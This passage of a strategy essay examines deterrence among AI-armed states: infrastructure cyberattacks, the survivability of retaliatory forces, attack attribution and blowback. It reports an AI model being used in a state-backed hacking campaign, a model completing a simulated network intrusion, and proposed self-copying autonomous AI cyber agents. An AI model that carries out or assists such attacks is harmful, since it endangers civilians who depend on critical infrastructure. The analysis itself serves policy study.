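Shared software can spread a failure much more widely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Most organisations recovered from this accident within days because the company quickly explained the fix, which an attacker would not have done.

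AI could concentrate the risk further. If many firms hand their planning, customer service and logistics to AI models that a few companies run in a few dozen large data centres, one attack can interrupt all of them. States would target the same data centres under MAIM to stop a rival's AI project. The firms could return to older methods only if they had kept the staff and the paperwork. In most countries this dependence is still developing, so claims about how much damage such an attack would do are forecasts.

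AI also makes it cheaper to find ways into computer systems. At a US government contest in August 2025, automated systems found most of the software flaws the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $150 per task. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported false findings.

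In April 2026 Anthropic held back a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release after it found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. Developers have since released stronger models.

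These results weaken Lindsay's argument about the effort such attacks require. Suppose that breaking into one utility takes ten specialists one year. Attacking 100 utilities at once would take 1,000 specialists, which few states could spare. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, it would take 100. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix their own flaws, but a small water company may be slow to install the fixes.

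In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect states to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help, and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies because threatening civilians is a powerful form of coercion. Unlike drones and other physical weapons, which run out of fuel and ammunition, these agents can copy themselves and keep attacking. Dubber and Lazar conclude that they could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds superintelligence.

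They found no public evidence that any state had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They identified the last stage, deciding what to do inside a network and doing it, as the weakest, and did not estimate how much damage an attack would cause. Getting into more networks does not by itself make the damage last longer. To cause a months-long blackout, the attacker would still have to wreck equipment that takes months to replace. That requires understanding how each plant works and getting past safety devices that may not be connected to any network. AI may help with that too, but the published tests mostly measure the ability to break into networks.

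The most damaging attack on an AI-armed state would probably combine malware, to cause confusion, with missiles or drones, to destroy the parts that are hardest to replace. Between neighbours, or states with many long-range missiles, such an attack could plausibly cut off a large share of a country's electricity for months. It would require no new technology. The number of deaths would depend heavily on the season, food and water stocks, and help from abroad.

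Dubber and Lazar recommend that governments pay for "analogue redundancy", meaning equipment that people can run without computers. Utilities and factories have reason to spend little on it, because manual controls and the staff who can use them cost money every year and may never be needed. A state that keeps them gives its enemies less to threaten but loses some efficiency.

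## Whether a retaliatory force would survive a first strike

The damage estimates for drones, pathogens and malware are mostly based on a state using everything it has built, but a state retaliating after a first strike could use only what survived. Nuclear powers rely mainly on submarines to keep some weapons safe from a first strike, and the non-nuclear weapons have no obvious equivalent.

### What makes a submarine safe

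In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss how nuclear forces survive. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are quiet in a noisy ocean that covers tens of millions of square miles. They are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine would still face devastating retaliation.

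A force can have this protection even when its existence and size are public. McNamara could announce that the United States had 41 missile submarines without helping the Soviet Union find any of them at sea.

The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy thinks it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that better undersea sensors and underwater drones can protect submarines as well as threaten them. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls submarines the most survivable part of the American arsenal but also the most brittle, because losing one, or losing contact with it, puts all its missiles out of action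 at once.

### One leak against a hundred sites

Non-nuclear forces mostly have to rely on secrecy, dispersal or quick replacement to survive. Suppose a state stores its drones at 100 hidden sites. If the enemy finds 90 of the sites and destroys 90 percent of those, it destroys 81 sites and 19 survive.

If there is also a 5 percent chance that a defector or an intrusion into the state's computers gives the enemy the whole list, and that the enemy then destroys every site, the average number of survivors falls only from 19 to 18. But the chance of losing all 100 sites rises from less than one in a billion, if they survive or fail independently, to one in 20.

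The average is also misleading because an enemy knows when it has obtained the list and can wait until then to attack. If the risk of exposure is 5 percent a year, the enemy has a 40 percent chance of getting the list within ten years. Building more sites does not help much, because more people have to know about them. Splitting the force between two organisations that know nothing of each other helps a great deal. If each has a 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance that the enemy gets both lists is one in 400.

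A biological stock would take up little space, so satellites would be of limited use in finding it. Defection by the people who work on it is a greater danger. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the agency that ran the research, defected to the United States in 1992. Koblentz cites both cases, along with that of Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, who fled to Jordan in 1995.

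The Soviet biological weapons programme had hidden its full extent for nearly 20 years when Pasechnik defected. One such leak in 20 years works out to 5 percent a year, although a single case cannot establish a rate. An enemy could exploit a leak like this without bombing anything, by stocking the right vaccines and treatments. The Soviet Union still had its nuclear weapons, but a state that relied on pathogens alone would have had no other deterrent.

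An enemy cannot bomb access planted in its networks, but it can search for that access before starting a war. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group, kept its access to some American networks for years. Once investigators have learned to recognise an intrusion in one network, though, they can look for it in others, so here too one discovery can expose the rest. Routine software updates may also close some of the routes in, even if nobody is looking. Winter-Levy adds that a state cannot safely test malware on the real target, so it may not know whether its surviving access would work.

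### Survivors have to do enough harm

Conventional missiles and drones have already faced first strikes. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Israel's Operation Rising Lion in June 2025 significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. Iran still fired many of them. In the 2026 war, Iran hit Gulf data centres within days and was still launching missiles in July. Cheap, scattered weapons can evidently survive months of attack by much stronger air forces, but the prospect of retaliation did not deter the attacks on Iran in 2025 or 2026.

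Nineteen surviving nuclear missiles could still destroy 19 cities, but drones from 19 surviving depots might do little damage because defences could stop most of them. Suppose each of the 100 sites holds 100,000 drones, and the enemy's defences can stop one million. If all 10 million drones were launched, nine million would get through. If only 19 sites survived, they would launch 1.9 million drones, and 900,000 would get through. Destroying about four-fifths of the force would therefore prevent nine-tenths of the damage.

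A state might also rely on its factories to replace what it loses. Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day. At that rate, a country that lost every stored drone but no factories would need more than a month to make another million. The prospect of new drones might worry an enemy that expects a long war, but a government that hopes to win in two weeks may ignore it. Factories are also fixed targets, and they need electricity and parts that an enemy can cut off.

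Generous and colleagues worry that AI could help an enemy discover how to block American retaliation faster than the United States can modify weapons that take a decade or more to build. They propose preparing many different means of retaliation, because one discovery is unlikely to defeat them all, and continuing to invent new ones. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

### Operation Spider's Web

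On 1 June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had hidden inside Russia. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukrainian agents smuggled in about 150 small drones and concealed them in wooden cabins on ordinary trucks. The Russian drivers did not know what they were carrying. Near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. One target, Belaya in Siberia, was about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine.

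Russia came close to discovering the plan. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that one driver found the drones after noticing that a roof had moved. His employer told him they were for monitoring wildlife, and he believed it. Another driver died when his cabin caught fire and exploded. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, reports that explosions on the way also prevented the attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Far East. It quotes the Security Service as saying that some drones lost their signal and finished the mission using AI.

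The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU will strike the enemy where they consider themselves unreachable* puts Russian losses at 41 aircraft, worth more than $7 billion. Other counts of the aircraft destroyed are much lower. *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) cites a senior NATO official, and *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports the American estimate. Janes studied satellite images and drone footage, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* compares the work of several open-source analysts.

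| Source | Aircraft destroyed | All aircraft hit |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | No separate figure | 41 |
| Senior NATO official | 10–13 | 40 |
| US officials | About 10 | About 20 |
| Janes | 12 | 14–22 |
| Analysts compared by The Insider | 12–15 | Up to 23 |

The Ukrainian and NATO figures for aircraft hit nearly match, so the larger disagreement is about how many the drones put out of action. Ukraine also claimed to have struck 34 percent of Russia's cruise missile bombers. Janes had counted 129 of these before the attack, so 34 percent would be 44 aircraft, more than Ukraine's claimed total, which also included transport and radar planes. Janes listed 11 bombers as destroyed, about 9 percent of the fleet. This was still a serious loss because Russia stopped building those models decades ago.

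The operation shows that a state can hide launchers within reach of its enemy's most valuable weapons. It is weaker evidence that hidden launchers could serve as a second-strike force. Ukraine chose when to attack, so it had to keep the plan secret only until then, and the plan was nearly exposed at least once. A retaliatory force would have to stay hidden for years and be ready whenever the enemy attacked. Storing the drones at home would be easier, but they would have much further to fly.

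The bombers, by contrast, were parked in the open at well-known bases, much like the fleet Wohlstetter warned about in 1958. According to Liang, General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, told an industry conference the next day that the United States might wonder what it would do in the same position.

Russia's bombers are still exposed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia lost half its Tu-95 fleet since 2022* (2026) reports that satellite images from October showed only 24 operational Tu-95MS bombers, out of 55 in service before the invasion. Of those 24, 22 were at Ukrainka, the base that Ukraine's trucks failed to reach in 2025. Its distance from Ukraine offers some protection, but a single successful attack there could now remove most of the operational Tu-95MS fleet. Aircraft at other known airfields are also at risk. Militarnyi's *Biggest Losses Since Operation Spiderweb*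 (2026) reports that Russia lost at least 11 military aircraft in October 2026, its worst month since Spider's Web. A missile destroyed two of them at the Marinovka airfield.

### AI for searching and AI for hiding

Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could sort through them and greatly narrow the area where a mobile missile launcher might be. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI might also make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines.

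Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle to finding submarines is cost. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford dense networks of radar satellites to spot submarines and underwater drones to follow them, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures. This argument applies when one state has a large lead in AI. If two AI-armed states had similar abilities, searching and hiding would both become cheaper for each of them.

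Hiding can also be very cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy vehicles and moving launchers at night or under cloud. Drones are easier to hide than missile launchers, because a launcher is a large, distinctive vehicle and drones can sit in any warehouse. Suppose the state with 100 real sites adds 400 empty ones that look the same. The enemy again finds 90 percent of the sites, but has enough weapons to attack only 90 of them. Choosing at random, it would hit 18 real sites on average and destroy about 16, leaving 84 instead of 19.

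AI may also help an enemy tell real warehouses from decoys by combining purchase records, deliveries and phone traffic. If a state uses one AI system to manage its stores, a single intrusion into that system could reveal the location of every drone. Malware planted in an enemy's networks for retaliation may be even more vulnerable than drones, because the enemy can use AI to search its own networks continuously.

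An attacker also has to trust its search for the other side's weapons. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Such doubts protect a nuclear arsenal because one mistake could lead to the destruction of several cities. They protect drone depots much less, since an attacker can tolerate missing a few.

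### Orders, delegation and striking first

Surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their use. Lalwani says that the American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, and that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

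A drone or cyber force that takes its orders from AI in data centres would have weaker protection, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres suggest. Drones with onboard AI can finish a mission without a communications link, as some apparently did in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, but they still need an order to launch. A government could let local commanders give that order if they lose contact with the capital, as Iraq did with some of its missiles in 1991, or leave the decision to a computer.

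*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the case for automating nuclear launch, which is that faster weapons leave leaders less time to respond and AI might make warning systems more accurate. Very few scholars support the idea, and its critics consider it highly dangerous. Leaders might be more willing to automate non-nuclear retaliation because a mistake would kill fewer people, but such a mistake could still start a war.

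Fragile forces also make striking first more attractive, as American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* points out. If damage is proportional to the number of sites, and striking first would prevent the enemy's attack, the condition for waiting, *q* × *F* < *R*, means that waiting is better as long as the chance of an enemy attack is smaller than the share of the enemy's sites that would survive a first strike. If 90 of 100 sites would survive, waiting is better until the chance of attack reaches 90 percent. If 19 would survive, a 20 percent chance is enough to favour striking first, and if a defector has revealed every site, almost any chance is enough.

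A government can protect its force in a crisis by moving it out of storage, but the enemy may mistake this for preparation to attack. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) identifies the same problem with a Russian missile designed to fly for very long periods. Launching it early to keep it safe could discourage escalation or look like the start of a war. Thousands of trucks leaving drone depots would be just as ambiguous. Pimpale expects fear of AI to cause trouble long before the technology can expose a force, because governments may shorten their decision times and plan to launch on warning.

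Russia's reaction to Ukraine's Spider's Web attack shows the value of a secure reserve. Russia's published policy allows nuclear use in response to attacks that undermine its nuclear forces, and Ukraine had destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones. It probably had several reasons, but its submarines and silos were untouched, so it lost little by waiting. A state whose whole deterrent was at the airfields Ukraine attacked, or in depots the enemy had just found, would have been under far more pressure to use what it had left.

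## Whether the attacker would be identified

Ukraine claimed Operation Spider's Web on the day it happened, so Russia knew who was responsible. A government facing an unexplained epidemic, blackout or severed cable might take months or years to find out. Its retaliatory force could survive intact and still fail to deter attackers who expected to stay hidden.

### From evidence to retaliation

Attribution means identifying an attacker confidently enough to act, and it takes three steps. First, investigators gather technical evidence, such as a pathogen's genome or a malicious program's code, to try to trace the weapon's origin. Intelligence analysts and ministers then judge which state, if any, was responsible, since a pathogen may have been stolen from a laboratory and hackers sometimes work for themselves. Finally, the government needs a case strong enough to justify retaliation to its allies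 and its own public.

Doubt at any step lowers *p*, the probability of punishment in the deterrence condition. Suppose each of the three steps has a 60 percent chance of succeeding once the one before it has. Retaliation then follows about 22 percent of attacks. If retaliation would do 100 units of damage, the attacker's expected loss is about 22, enough to deter an attack worth 10 units to it. If retaliation would do only 20 units, the expected loss is about 4, and the attack goes ahead.

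A government could raise *p* by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then punish the wrong state more often, and that also weakens deterrence. A state that expects others to blame it whatever it does gains less by holding back. If *e* is the chance of suffering retaliation for an attack it did not make, the condition becomes

(*p* − *e*) × *C* > *G*

Suppose retaliation would do 30 units of damage and an attacker would suffer it half the time, an expected loss of 15. If a state that did not attack still had a 20 percent chance of suffering it, its expected loss would be 6. An attack would then add only 9 to a state's expected loss, so a prize of 10 would make attacking worthwhile.

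Strong states can worry less about persuading others of who attacked them. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher formerly at Oxford, points out in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) that the United States could retaliate alone, so it needs only enough evidence to convince itself. A weaker victim has to win over allies or international bodies, which takes evidence it can show them. Two AI-armed great powers would be closer to the United States' situation, though either would want its allies' support in a long war.

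### Outbreaks without a culprit

The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979 shows how long a state can keep up a denial. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The US government voiced suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team that found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on one day in early April 1979. Farm animals had died further along the same line.

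The United States had strong reason to investigate the outbreak, yet it took 13 years and a confession to settle the cause. But the Soviet Union controlled the site and the records, while a state attacked at home could interview patients and map the outbreak within days.

The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people and, according to Koblentz, infected 17 others. The notes inside praised Allah and wished death to America, and some officials and commentators suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the government later agreed to pay about $5.8 million in compensation. Genetic analysis of the spores eventually led the FBI to a flask at the US Army's own biodefence institute. Bruce Ivans, the microbiologist in charge of the flask, died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI closed the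 case in 2010.

*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) puts the cost of investigating the anthrax letters at $100 million and cites the National Academy of Sciences' conclusion that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. In February 2003, while the investigation was still under way, US secretary of state Colin Powell presented the case for war with Iraq at the United Nations. He held up a small vial and recalled that less than a teaspoon of anthrax had shut down the Senate. He did not accuse Iraq of sending the letters, but the fear they had caused helped his case.

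Investigators have not settled the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory accident was more likely than natural spread from animals. That June the World Health Organization's expert group said the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not shared the necessary data.

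*Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024) concludes from debates like the one over COVID-19's origin that governments cannot deter biological attacks by threatening punishment. That goes too far, because governments struggled to explain COVID-19 partly because nobody could tell whether a crime had taken place. An attack meant to cripple a great power might start in several cities at once, during a crisis, and intelligence agencies might have intercepted messages about it. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) counts such context and intelligence as evidence alongside laboratory forensics.

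### Tracing engineered DNA

Genetic engineers can achieve the same result in many ways, and their choices reflect their training and habits. Software can learn to recognise the signature these choices form. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 plasmids, small DNA molecules that laboratories often engineer, from 2,230 laboratories. Alley and colleagues then improved on its accuracy. PlasmidHawk, described in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021), also displays the DNA fragments behind each match so that a person can check them. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a public contest that attracted 299 teams.

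| Method | Right laboratory on first guess | Right laboratory within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Contest winner, in Crook and colleagues | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined, in Crook and colleagues | 83.1% | 95.1% |

These results are impressive because the later methods chose among more than 1,300 candidates. But all the plasmids came from Addgene, a public repository whose contributors identify themselves. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from such collections, and it may be impossible to obtain data from secret ones. If there were a 20 percent chance that the attacker's laboratory was in the data, software that is right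 82 percent of the time on known laboratories would identify it in only about 16 percent of cases.

A partial solution is to identify the country instead of the laboratory, which assumes that a secret laboratory works in similar ways to open laboratories in the same country. Alley and colleagues identified the right country, out of 33, for 75.8 percent of plasmids from outside the United States. However, American laboratories supplied more than half of all the plasmids, and the method did worse on countries with few samples. The states with the least open science are therefore likely to be the hardest to identify.

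Investigators also need to know how far to trust a match. For three of the four winning entries in the contest, the software's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 23.5 percentage points, so an official could not safely take a stated confidence of 90 percent to mean a 90 percent chance that the match was correct.

The software may be more useful for clearing suspects. The winning entry included the right laboratory in its top 11 candidates 95 percent of the time. Even the combined prizewinners needed a list of 177 to reach 99 percent. Ruling out most of the world's laboratories could stop a government from punishing an innocent state, which lowers *e* in the condition above.

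Even a perfect match between a pathogen and a laboratory would not prove who ordered an attack. Some methods of altering a pathogen leave no recognisable trace, and Lewis and colleagues warn that an attacker could copy another laboratory's signature. Whoever designed the pathogen may also have had nothing to do with its release. In the 2001 anthrax attacks, a correct match would have led to an American army laboratory, but it would not have shown who posted the letters.

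### Cyberattacks and sabotage

Governments have become quicker to name the state behind a cyberattack, though the record is uneven. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures in less than four weeks. Western governments took about eight months to blame Russia for the NotPetya malware of 2017. In February 2022 the White House blamed Russia for an attack on Ukrainian banks within three days. Private security companies now help with much of the investigation, and intelligence agencies sometimes watch attackers from inside the attackers' own networks.

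Investigators can agree on which state was behind an attack before they agree on which of its agencies was involved. On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. The security company ESET blamed a group tied to Russian military intelligence. Poland's national response team found links to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. This difference hardly matters for deciding whether to retaliate against Russia.

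Physical sabotage has been harder to resolve. On 26 September 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which were built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Many Western politicians suspected Russia. Moscow accused Britain, and the American journalist Seymour Hersh accused the United States. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone. German investigators, who had traced a hired yacht, came to suspect a group of Ukrainians. Italy arrested one suspect in August 2025 and handed him over to Germany that November. A Polish court refused to extradite another, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said extradition was not in Poland's interest. Ukraine's government denies involvement.

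Three years of investigation produced suspects but no agreed answer about which government, if any, gave the order. Early suspicion fell on Russia, which partly owned the pipelines, and seems to have been wrong. If Germany had retaliated against Russia in the first week, it would probably have punished Russia for an attack it did not commit.

In other European cases, the evidence has run out at different points:

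- **Cables.** On Christmas Day 2024 a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, and Finnish police soon boarded the *Eagle S*, an oil tanker whose anchor had dragged along the seabed. Prosecutors charged three officers, who denied acting deliberately. In October 2025 a Helsinki court ruled that Finland had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the damage was sabotage.
- **Parcels.** In July 2024 parcels sent from Lithuania caught fire at courier depots in Germany, Poland and Britain. Lithuanian prosecutors announced 15 suspects in September 2025 and said that people linked to Russian military intelligence had organised the plot.
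- **Railways.** An explosion damaged a Polish line leading towards Ukraine in November 2025. Within days, Tusk blamed two Ukrainians working for Russia, who had already left for Belarus.
- **Drones.** When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, nobody doubted whose they were, but President Trump suggested that it could have been a mistake. Later that month drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for several hours. Denmark's prime minister would not rule out Russia, but the police did not identify an operator.

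None of these incidents led to military retaliation, even where governments were confident that Russia was to blame. Poland, for example, responded by closing Russian consulates. The damage was too small to risk a war over, so better forensics would have changed little.

### Whether large attacks give themselves away

Some scholars think larger attacks are easier to attribute. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, and that its quality depends on the time and resources a government is willing to commit. Jon Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) adds that a complicated attack on a valuable target gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake and the victim more reason to investigate. Anonymous attacks should therefore be common at low stakes and become rare as the stakes rise. The minor sabotage in Europe fits this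 pattern.

Identifying an attacker can be slow even when the stakes are high. The Nord Stream pipelines were worth billions and several governments investigated their sabotage, but the first arrest took almost three years. High stakes can also make governments reluctant to identify the attacker. The suspects were Ukrainian, Germany was one of Ukraine's main supporters, and Poland openly preferred not to help the prosecution.

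Another argument is that a state must claim a threat to gain influence from it, because nobody can bargain with an anonymous enemy. Gregory Lewis notes that attribution is largely irrelevant to weapons meant for open deterrence. Under mutual vulnerability, a state that retaliates wants everyone to know who struck back. Uncertainty about who attacked therefore matters mainly for a first strike that the attacker hopes to hide, since the source of an invasion or a missile barrage would be obvious.

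But an attacker might have reason to hide a large first strike. A blackout or epidemic could weaken a rival before a confrontation without giving it clear grounds to respond. Lewis guesses that about half the motive for seeking biological weapons comes from the prospect of covert attack, and that good attribution could remove at most half of that. Lewis therefore estimates that good attribution would probably reduce efforts to seek these weapons worldwide by 10 to 25 percent. The figures are one expert's judgement, but they suggest that forensics would be useful but not decisive.

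### War started by a third party

Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic" war, in which a third party tricks two powers into fighting each other. Lewis describes a biological version, in which a state attacks one rival and plants false evidence against another. The evidence would have to be convincing, and the victim would have to act before discovering the forgery.

Hackers have tried to make an attack look like someone else's work. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a marker copied from North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery within weeks, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

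Victims' own expectations can also lead them to blame the wrong attacker. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

The risk of blaming the wrong attacker grows as more groups acquire the means to attack. Suppose a victim considers its main rival ten times as likely to attack as any other capable group. If five other groups have the means, the probability that the rival is responsible is two in three before anyone examines the evidence. If 20 others have them, the probability falls to one in three, and a government that automatically blamed the rival would usually be wrong.

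Time is the best protection against forged evidence. A state whose forces are safe can spend months investigating, as the United States did in 2001. A state whose forces are vulnerable may feel it has to act against the first plausible suspect, which makes forgery more dangerous.

### What AI adds to forensics and deception

American planners expect AI to help investigators identify attackers. DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* describes government biodeterrence plans that include AI-enabled attribution, which would remove the "shield of anonymity" from attackers. INSS also proposes AI-based surveillance, which could expose a weapons programme before anyone uses the weapons.

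The evidence so far that an attacker could be identified is promising but thin. *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) describes a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of simulated data for signs that someone had altered or released a pathogen. An official spoke of improvements of "orders of magnitude" over current tools, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had also prepared the data, whereas a real attacker would be trying to mislead the software.

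Developers could also mark DNA that AI models design. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) tests a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in sequences from two models. The detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, even after a single base, one letter of the genetic code, was changed, added or removed. The false alarm rate for ordinary sequences was no more than 0.85 percent. That is low for checking one suspicious sample, but a search of a million ordinary sequences could produce up to 8,500 false alarms. The paper does not test whether an enemy could steal or forge the watermark, and a state that built its own model would have no reason to include one.

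AI can also help forgers. *PlasmidGPT*, a model trained on 153,208 plasmids, both identifies the laboratory a plasmid came from and generates new sequences, so investigators and forgers can use similar technology. In computer attacks, investigators have relied on clues such as clumsy translations, working hours and favourite tools. A hacker who hands the work to an AI agent leaves fewer of these clues.

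Some attackers will create new evidence by using a company's AI. Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaign it disclosed in November 2025 because the hackers had used its model, which left records of what they did. Outside researchers complained that the company published too little for them to check its account. Hackers who ran a freely available model on their own computers would leave no such records with a company.

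Fakes may interfere most with the last step, persuading the public. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video that appeared to show a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two jets spread widely online. Genuine recordings will also be easier to dismiss as fakes, which helps a guilty government because it only needs to create doubt.

However, attackers cannot be sure which forensic methods could identify them. Lewis calls the result "deterrence by difficulty," in which an attacker who has to evade several kinds of forensics spends more, accepts a less effective weapon, and still runs some risk of discovery.

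### Joint investigation

Independent investigators could make an accusation more believable. The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks at a member state's request, using experts that governments nominate. Yassif, Korol and Kane write in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection that secretaries-general have used this power three times for chemical weapons and never for biological ones. These investigations depend on voluntary contributions, and a government needs strong evidence of an attack before it can credibly request one. The World Health Organization usually responds first to an outbreak, but it may be unwilling to investigate a crime.

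Yassif and colleagues propose a Joint Assessment Mechanism for outbreaks of unknown origin. A small permanent team in the secretary-general's office would analyse data continuously and could begin an assessment quickly, without waiting for a state to make an accusation. Ahmet Üzümcü, the former head of the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban, has suggested a separate International Biotech Organization, which would send experts to identify a pathogen and advise local doctors at the same time.

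Siegmann prefers an existing procedure under the Biological Weapons Convention that lets members demand a meeting to discuss suspected violations. Siegmann wants accusers to publish their questions beforehand and independent experts to examine the evidence. Russia used the procedure in 2022 to press its claims about laboratories in Ukraine, and the meeting settled nothing. When Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, only China voted with it.

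Great powers can also stop an investigation that goes against their interests. The UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a joint team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and Russia blocked its renewal in 2017. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia within eight days, without waiting for an international verdict. It shared intelligence with its allies, and at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats.

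An AI-armed great power would probably trust its own agencies over a UN team. International investigators might be most useful to it when there had been no attack. If a frightened government suspected its rival of starting an epidemic, an early finding by outsiders that the disease had come from animals could give it a reason not to retaliate.

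## Whether the effects could be controlled

Even after a government has survived an attack and identified the attacker, fear of blowback makes it less likely to carry out its threat. This lowers *p*, the chance of punishment.

Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of being able to retaliate. A contagious disease would do 1,000 units of damage to the enemy, but it might do as much at home, so the enemy sees only a 2 percent chance that the state's leaders would release it if they could. The expected damage is 10 units. Drones would do only 50 units of damage, but the enemy sees an 80 percent chance that the leaders would launch them if they could, so the expected damage is 20 units. The drones deter more, despite doing less damage, because the enemy thinks the leaders would be more willing to use them.

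The risk of blowback differs greatly among weapons that stay where their users aim them, weapons that spread on their own, and autonomous weapons that malfunction.

### Weapons that stay where they are aimed

Baum preferred non-contagious biological agents because their effects are mainly local. A toxin that drifted abroad would thin out, so it would take an enormous quantity to do serious harm worldwide. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is consistent with this. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the people who fell ill lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, although animals fell ill up to 60 kilometres away.

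The effects can last for decades, though. British anthrax tests in 1942 and 1943 left Gruinard, a small Scottish island, off limits until 1990. Such contamination would matter a lot to a neighbour or to an army that meant to occupy the ground, but little to a state retaliating against a distant enemy.

Drones are even easier to confine, since they stop when their batteries run out. Choussat points out that battlefield drones still need people to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. A swarm sent to kill anyone it finds in a distant city would not need to make that distinction. The most indiscriminate use of drones is therefore one of the easiest for the attacker to control, as long as none of its own people are in the city.

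### Why an epidemic is hard to bound

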